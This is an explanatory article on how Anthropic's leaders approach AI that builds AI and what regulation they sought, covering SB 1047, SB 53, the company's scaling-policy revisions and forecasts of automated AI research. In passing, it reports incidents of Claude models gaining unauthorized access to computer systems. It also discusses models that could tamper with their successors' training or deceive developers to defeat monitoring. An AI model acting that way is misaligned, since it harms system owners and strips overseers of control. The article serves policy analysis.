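# Anthropic's leaders on AI that builds AI, and what they ask of government

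## What recursive self-improvement means, and Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with several other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since 2024 the company and both men have argued publicly about how governments should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. In 2026 much of that argument turned to AI that helps build better AI.

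Their texts do not all carry the same authority. Amodei's essays appear on his personal website and give his own opinions, though he sometimes announces company decisions in them. Clark writes a newsletter, Import AI, under his own name. Anthropic takes positions as a company in its letters to lawmakers, whoever signs them, and in its published safety policy. A few texts are harder to classify as personal or official. For example, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) for The Anthropic Institute, a part of the company, and they use "we" for Anthropic throughout.

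### From filtering data to building successors

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means using AI models to build better AI models, which then help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that RSI is a spectrum, not something a company either does or does not do. At one end are tasks AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter training data or making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, and no human intervenes or understands the process. Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet, that it may be able to soon, and that any company would be ill-advised to try it. Lifland (2026) reproduces the passage about the spectrum in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting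 group AI Futures Project.

When Favaro and Clark write "recursive self-improvement" without a qualifier, they mean only the far end, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Their statement that "we are not there yet" is therefore consistent with Amodei's remark that companies have done a mundane version for years. Amodei's far end also combines the loss of human control with the loss of human understanding, which could happen separately. For example, people might keep approving every change to a training system long after they stopped understanding what the changes did.

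This work happens inside companies. A developer that has finished training a model can have its own researchers use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, weeks before any customer sees it. Some models may never reach customers. The chart of code output that Anthropic published in 2026 marks separate dates for Claude Mythos Preview's internal access and its release. A law that requires testing only before public release does not cover the interval between the two, which is when RSI would take place, because a model could help train its replacement before any outsider had examined it. Amodei's November 2026 proposals, as Lifland quotes them, therefore call for a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally. They would also let the government block either activity, and would add a waiting period before a new model may help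 improve later ones.

### Anthropic's rules for itself

Anthropic adopted a voluntary code, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any American law dealt with these risks. The policy ties the safeguards around a model to what the model can do. The October 2024 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was the first with a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which the company gave a number.

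Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with the gains from better methods. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run another factor of 3 (this last figure was an informal guess). Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. The threshold was two average years of progress in one year, which is 35 squared, or roughly 1,000 times.

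A model past that line needed, at a minimum, security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected to require more, including a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. If the security was not ready, the company would pause training any model of equal or greater capability until it was. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

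In February 2026 the company made that exception the general rule. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's original promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. The company's reason was a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their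 own models to be safe, until it can do the same.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as a dropped pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The 2024 footnote weakens that charge somewhat, since anyone who read it knew the promise had an exception. But the promise had made pausing the default, and Anthropic could depart from it only if a competitor behaved badly. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has favorable evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

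Competition is a real problem as well as a convenient excuse. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from outside the industry, proposed a stricter rule. A lab would pause once AI had plausibly helped it make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, unless it had very strong security, monitoring and a third party to sign off on major decisions. But the note's suggested speed limit on development would lapse if obeying it would leave a lab behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

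Version 3.0 did add a disclosure requirement for internal use. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which must cover any unreleased model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It has 30 days after deciding that a model qualifies to publish a discussion of it, and the requirement does not stop Anthropic from using the model in the meantime.

### SB 1047 and the July letter

SB 1047 was a California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, no model that advanced was yet known to exist. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, so the bill would have regulated work inside the company, unlike a rule that covered only releases. The protocol had to include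 testing that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. TelecomLive's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* called the shutdown requirement "effectively a kill switch".

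A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance that developers had to consider. The state could also have sued for large penalties over an inadequate protocol, even if nobody had been harmed. Most of Anthropic's objections to the bill concerned this pre-harm enforcement.

Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, signed it. Dempsey wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes the company listed. He accepted that the danger was real and that private companies had too little incentive to manage it. But he objected that AI safety had no established best practices for a state to enforce, so legislators and a new agency without experience building frontier models might be wrong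 about what works.

Instead, he proposed deterrence. Every covered developer would have to publish a protocol and tell the truth about following it, but the state would not prescribe its contents. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey argued that courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses one to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, he reasoned, so it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

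Dempsey's letter accepted some enforcement before harm, though some accounts describe it as rejecting all of it. His detailed list would have let the state act against a company that failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But he wanted to remove the state's power to penalize a company for honestly following a weak protocol. He also asked for many changes that had little to do with this principle, such as narrower protection for whistleblowers and the end of a rule on uniform pricing for computing power.

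### The amended bill, the August letter and the veto

The Assembly committee amended the bill in mid-August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, which Amodei signed, the company described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the version it had suggested.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the amended bill did, by Amodei's account |
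|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could also set binding requirements for auditors |
| Confine pre-harm enforcement to a few grounds | Narrowed it substantially, but let the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm |
| Make the quality of the protocol count in deciding liability | Did so |
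| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Left the notice period too short |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Left them too broad |

Amodei concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but immediately added that the company was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Most of the industry was less supportive. A Reuters story in ThePrint listed objections from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which wanted the federal government to regulate AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto and called the requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also still saw substantial problems after the amendments.

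In his August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI, especially in cyberattacks and biology, might be possible in as little as one to three years. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars could start to make sense in perhaps two to three years, once best practices had settled. By these estimates, serious misuse could become possible as early as August 2025, a year before August 2026, the earliest that such rules might make sense.

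The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He criticized it for selecting models by their cost and computing power without regard to whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Anthropic's objections had been different, and it had accepted this way of selecting models.

### Was 2024 too early for binding rules?

The best evidence for Anthropic's argument comes from the failures of its own policy. Dempsey said Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting it, yet its first use in a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. The October 2024 revision fixed more specific problems. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to replicate itself autonomously, but 13 months later Anthropic concluded that abilities at that level did not call for them. The policy had also required a full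 round of tests every three months, which led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, so the company changed the interval to six months. Anthropic's board can approve such changes in a meeting, whereas a legislature would have had to pass another bill.

By July 2026, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated research no longer referred to an entry-level researcher. The threshold was now met if a model could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons plausibly connected with automation. Perhaps the old threshold was badly chosen. But a threshold is also much easier to move when the company approaching it is the one that set it, which is a large part of the case for putting such thresholds in law.

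Even the original version of SB 1047 would have had developers write their own protocols. But its "reasonable assurance" standard and the guidance still to come from the new agency could have locked in the wrong requirements. That objection became much weaker once the Assembly removed the agency and narrowed the penalties, which probably explains most of the difference between Dempsey's letter and Amodei's.

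Supporters of the bill answered that waiting for harm means waiting too long. The California State Assembly analysis opens with an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In a forum thread about Dempsey's letter, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, a commenter called the passage on deterrence "particularly concerning". The worry is presumably that a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters least when the potential harm is greatest. Dempsey had written that skeptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

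The supporters have the better argument on timing, and Amodei's own dates strengthen it. If misuse could come a year before prescriptive rules made sense, the public would have had only published plans and the prospect of litigation to protect it during that year. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in the August letter. He warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices with no consequence beyond public disapproval, and he suggested liability, private regulators or insurance rules as stronger incentives.

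Deterrence looks weakest for AI that builds AI, a subject that neither Dempsey nor Amodei raised in the letters. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a model widely used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The company's mistake would have harmed nobody when it was made, and a court might have to trace the damage back through several generations of models to a flaw in that company's protocol.

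In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not. He writes that under a fixed list of requirements, items of little importance would probably take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks would be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policy, but he gives no data, and the 95% seems to be an illustration. He also describes the bill inaccurately, calling it a law, which it never became, and counting both letters as his own. He says the conclusion was that transparency was the right demand for that period, and Anthropic (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53. By November 2026 he was asking for more than the July letter had. Mowshowitz (2026),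 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him rejecting the view that liability is enough to ensure safety without regulation.

On October 31, 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published a general appeal to governments. *The Case for Targeted Regulation* asked for simple, narrow laws that would make developers publish policies like Anthropic's and give them reasons to make those policies effective, much as Amodei had advised Newsom. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026. That was four months before the earliest date when Amodei had thought prescriptive rules might make sense.

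## 2025: a forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, and the case for transparency laws

Four months after that appeal, Anthropic had a new administration to persuade. Donald Trump's White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public what should go in it. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6, 2025 with a ten-page submission built around a forecast. The company wrote that "powerful AI" would arrive during Trump's term and "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It gave powerful AI four properties:

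1. Its intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a very capable employee.
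4. It can act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

### What Anthropic asked the White House for

Most of the requests concerned national security. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, and asked it to keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which already had testing agreements with AI companies. As evidence of danger, it said that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious.

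Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls on chips. It wanted to stop sales of the H20 chip to China, which existing rules allowed. Buyers in many countries could also order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. It proposed classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new security standards for computing clusters to protect the labs from theft.

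The remaining requests were about growth. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. It urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one. It also wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses how they use AI, so that officials could anticipate economic disruption.

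Anthropic wrote in the submission that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be two years away, but did not mention that such AI might work on the next model. The closest it came was to propose a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models". The omission is strange because the company's own policy had contained a threshold for automated AI research since the previous October.

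The submission also proposed few obligations for developers. Anthropic said the government should require safety tests if evidence emerged of critical national security risks, but that officials first needed the capacity to judge such evidence. Until then, it wanted the administration to encourage companies to disclose more. When the administration published its plan, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. It still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard.

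### How firm was the date?

The submission referred readers to Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, for more on the forecast. Anthropic's web summary credited the date to the essay: "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", the company stated, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". But Amodei had given 2026 only as the earliest date powerful AI might arrive. He wrote that it might also take far longer, and then set the question of timing aside.

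His spoken estimate that month was also looser. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that existing trends would lead to such systems in "two years, three years, maybe four", and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. That range, March 2027 to March 2029, begins roughly where the summary's range ends.

Anthropic also changed the definition in its submission, leaving out two of the six properties in Amodei's essay. One is that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The other is that the copies could work separately or together. These two properties make the system a country of geniuses rather than a single genius. They also matter most for recursive self-improvement, because they would let a company add a very large research staff overnight.

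### The forecast against the evidence of late 2026

Amodei's essay gives some concrete tests of Nobel-level intellect, including proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. AI systems can now do both, and mathematicians had tried for generations to prove some of the theorems. So AI meets the condition in mathematics and probably in much of computer science. Biology and engineering are harder to judge because ideas in those fields have to be tested by experiment, so it is still unproven that AI meets the condition in "most disciplines".

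The condition about interfaces is mostly met. AI agents browse the web, run programs and operate computers, sometimes without permission. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) now links to a later notice about three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It is unclear from the submission whether a single system has to handle text, audio and video equally well.

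AI models have quickly become better at working independently for long periods. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That meets the condition for tasks of hours and, in software, of days. It is less clear that a model can work alone for weeks on tasks that nobody can check automatically. The three incidents also count against the comparison with a capable employee, who would be expected to ask before entering someone else's computers.

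Control of physical equipment is the furthest behind, as companies are still agreeing on how to connect the machines. Anthropic has given only a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers a preview of a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices safely.

By June 2026, Amodei did not think the forecast had come true. He wrote that month that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between more computing power and greater ability, held for "only a year or two longer". Five months earlier he had also said it could be one to two years away, so the expected date had moved back by almost five months. His June range starts in mid-2027, later than the "early 2027" in the web summary. The submission's wording allows until the end of 2027, and a forecast that something "could" happen "as soon as" a certain date can hardly be proved wrong.

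Even so, the forecast looks far better than it did to most people in March 2025. Among the predictions Lockwood collected, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expected human-level AI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, and the head of the Chinese company Baidu had put it more than ten years away. If powerful AI arrives a year later than Anthropic forecast, Anthropic will still have been closer than they were. Its mistake was to present an uncertain range to the public as narrower than it was, with a citation that did not support the claim.

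### Why the requests were so modest

Anthropic expected powerful AI within two years, so it might have asked for much more than better testing and data. An essay on policymaking in Import AI that spring, *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training* (Clark, 2025), suggests why it did not. Clark describes people who enter AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world, and he thinks they often do not realize how crazy they sound.

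He asks the reader to imagine a senior official already dealing with a war in Europe, possible price rises, a worsening rivalry between the US and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks. Then a young person with a PhD arrives and says that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone may die. To check this, the official has to take staff off other work. The experts they consult disagree about nearly everything. Some call the technology bullshit, some say it is important but should be left alone, and others expect it to kill everyone.

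Every available response has drawbacks. Export controls reduce a large industry's revenue and raise international tension. A new government institute needs people or funds that other groups want. Officials have to negotiate voluntary commitments with companies that have more staff working on the subject and nearly all the good information. A law requires the most political capital, and its sponsors will face attacks from both sides for years. If everything works, the official will have prevented a disaster that most people never believed in, and the person with the PhD will say that these were the minimum steps and the hard problems are still ahead.

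Clark offers no solution to this problem, and he writes that he is neither excusing policymakers nor criticizing the people who warn them. But his account fits the March submission well, since it proposed measures an official could defend without believing in catastrophe. Amodei confirmed much of this a year later, when he wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection had "felt like all that was possible". The weakness of this approach is that officials who have heard only the modest case may not be ready when the company asks for more.

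### The moratorium and the federal framework

By early June 2025 the Senate was considering a provision in Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws without setting federal rules in their place. Amodei attacked it in the *New York Times* on June 5. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling the motives "understandable", because inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and hurt the country's ability to compete with China. But he thought AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban. He said AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off".

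He objected mainly that states would lose the power to act while Washington did nothing, which he called "the worst of both worlds", according to Quartz. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard instead. The Senate later removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, an analyst named Mittelsteadt objected that no American law will matter if somebody abroad builds a catastrophic AI, and that such a law might hinder the use of AI for defense. This is a fair point about the limits of any national rule, but it does little to weaken Amodei's proposal, and Mittelsteadt himself called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go".

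Anthropic published its proposed standard on July 7. It was meant to suit Congress, a state or an international body, and to cover only the largest developers. As examples of where to draw the line, the company suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A covered developer would have to publish two things:

- a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from models acting against their developers' intentions, along with a statement that it is following the framework;
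- a system card for each model it releases, summarizing the tests, the results and the precautions taken.

Anthropic wanted to make it an offense to lie about compliance, but a developer that honestly published a weak framework would have broken no rule. Amodei had warned Newsom about this problem the previous August, yet Anthropic's 2025 framework included none of the stronger incentives he had suggested then. Anthropic defended its approach by arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good.

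The system card would also be due only when a model was released, which left internal use uncovered.

### SB 53

California went further on that point. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, which drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. Anthropic endorsed the new bill on September 8, 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The company still preferred a federal law but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

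The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces, sets two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish basic information about it on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

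| | SB 1047 before its August 2024 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | None, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
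| Timing of the main safety document | Before training began | No deadline tied to training, with a review at least once a year |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
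| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Government body | A new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance | The existing Office of Emergency Services, to receive reports |
| Penalties before any harm | Large penalties, including for an inadequate protocol | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking the company's own framework |

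California's SB 53 is close to what Hank Dempsey requested in Anthropic's letter of July 2024, including the 15 days for reporting an incident. It requires the disclosure he asked for but leaves out the other half of his proposal, liability for catastrophes, which was supposed to provide the deterrence that would make disclosure effective.

The fines can contribute little to that. The California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, among the bill's late amendments. Amodei reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a change like the one Anthropic made to its own policy in February 2026.

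### What SB 53 requires for models used internally

SB 53 gives more attention to internal deployment than Anthropic's July framework does. A large developer must explain how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight systems. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

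One kind of reportable incident is especially relevant to AI that builds AI. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

But under SB 53 the state can only read what companies send it. It cannot stop a company from using a model internally, and it may learn of a risk months after that use began. The public will learn even less, because the late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential.

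SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A model could greatly speed up the design of its successor, with its developer's full approval, and fit none of these descriptions. The law would not require the developer to report the acceleration itself.

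Anthropic worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about developers' tests, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. It did not ask for any change to the provisions on internal use.

Amodei says Anthropic later helped pass transparency laws in two other states, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while SB 53 was still in progress, noted that both that bill and the RAISE Act were aimed at large frontier developers. By June 2026 Amodei no longer considered transparency enough.

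### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a speech about his fear of AI. Clark (2025) says his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are sentient. He is frightened because something complex is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He wants AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's worries.

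David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

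Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei gave a longer reply, pointing to a $200 million defense agreement and Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan. He said the company had opposed only one proposed amendment to Trump's bill, the moratorium. On startups, he said that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

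The thresholds mostly support him. An ordinary startup builds products on other companies' models and never trains one with 10^26 operations. A small company that did train such a model would have to publish some basic facts and report serious incidents, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers. Anthropic's revenue was far above the cutoff for large developers. California's exemption was also more generous than Anthropic's own example, which put the cutoff at $100 million, a fifth of the level California chose.

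Anthropic kept the exemption when it later asked for stricter rules. Its June 2026 proposal (Anthropic, 2026) lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, but the rules would apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The spending test could cover a young company with little revenue.

"Principally responsible" is also hard to defend. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and a large coalition of civil society and labor groups supported it. Wiener had written SB 1047 without Anthropic's support, and the company spent the summer of 2024 trying to weaken it.

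A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed, so the law required little change from it and more from a large rival that published less. Anthropic openly wanted that effect, arguing that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Preventing such cutbacks is a reasonable public purpose, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, and we can't tell from the revenue thresholds which mattered more to the company. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a later opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for suspicion more generally, on the grounds that Amodei has a large financial stake in the AI race and heavier regulation would probably entrench his company.

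Clark had described the same danger in the spring. He wrote that when officials try to pass a law, companies usually fight them or, at best, cooperate while trying to bend the rules in their own favor. If self-interest shaped Anthropic's requests in 2025, it is more likely to show in the March submission than in SB 53. In that submission, the company asked the government to help supply its industry with 50 gigawatts of power and to buy AI for nearly every federal office.

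## 2026: the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026 about the dangers of powerful AI, gave a prominent place to the idea that such AI might work on the next model. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House had not mentioned this. Amodei argued that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress on the next generation of models because it now wrote much of the company's code. He thought the point where one generation builds the next autonomously "may be only 1–2 years away", which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028.

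Amodei gave no probability for the forecast. He called it an intuition and wrote that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. His evidence was mainly a decade of steady improvement and his own view from inside the company, and an outsider could check little of it.

### Clark's forecast

Clark gave more precise odds in *Automating AI Research*, the May 4 issue of Import AI. He put the chance at about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involved. If pressed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%. He and Amodei therefore differed more than they seemed to, because Amodei's two years end in January 2028, and Clark thought full automation would probably still be ahead then.

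Clark relied mainly on public tests of skills that AI research requires:

| Test | Task | Early score | Latest score Clark reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real bugs in open-source software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| METR time horizon | Complete tasks with 50% reliability, rated by how long they take a skilled person | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
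| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small models by further training | None given | 25–28%, against 51% for humans (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

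PostTrainBench has the most demanding human baseline, because the AI competes with versions of the same small models that professional researchers tuned for release. The AI scored about half as high as those versions. On the training-speed task, a person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic has warned against drawing strong conclusions from the 52-fold speedup, since its size depends on how inefficient the original program was.

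Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws, and he asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. But every test gives the AI a fixed goal and a score, which researchers don't have when they decide what to try next on a frontier model. Adding more tests of this kind does not fix that flaw. Clark acknowledges the flaw for one kind of work, writing the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, where success is unusually easy to verify.

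Clark argues that most AI research does not need much originality. He thinks it is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks, fix it and make it larger again. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. An AI that never had such an idea could still improve itself by doing the routine work, though more slowly. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he is unsure how much of the research it can do.

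Because of that doubt, Clark put the chance for 2027 at only 30%. He thought AI research needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. His best examples in May were modest. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. AI has since proved far harder theorems, so his reason for caution is much weaker now. Some of it remains, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new idea for a frontier model may take an expensive training run. Clark said that if full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency.

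### Errors that compound

Clark also worries about alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) once models train other models. He imagines an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy would fall to 95.1% after 50 generations (0.999^50) and 60.6% after 500 (0.999^500; Clark gives 60.5%).

The calculation assumes that every error passes to the next generation uncorrected. If people or other AI systems corrected nine errors in ten, accuracy would be 99.99% per generation and still 95.1% after 500 generations. The example could also be too optimistic, since Clark expects that techniques may break once models are smarter than their supervisors, and the 99.9% would then fall over time. At five new models a year, 500 generations would take a century, so the 500-generation result becomes a practical concern only if AI makes the generations much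 shorter.

### Anthropic's internal figures

On June 4, Clark and Marina Favaro published internal Anthropic data in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

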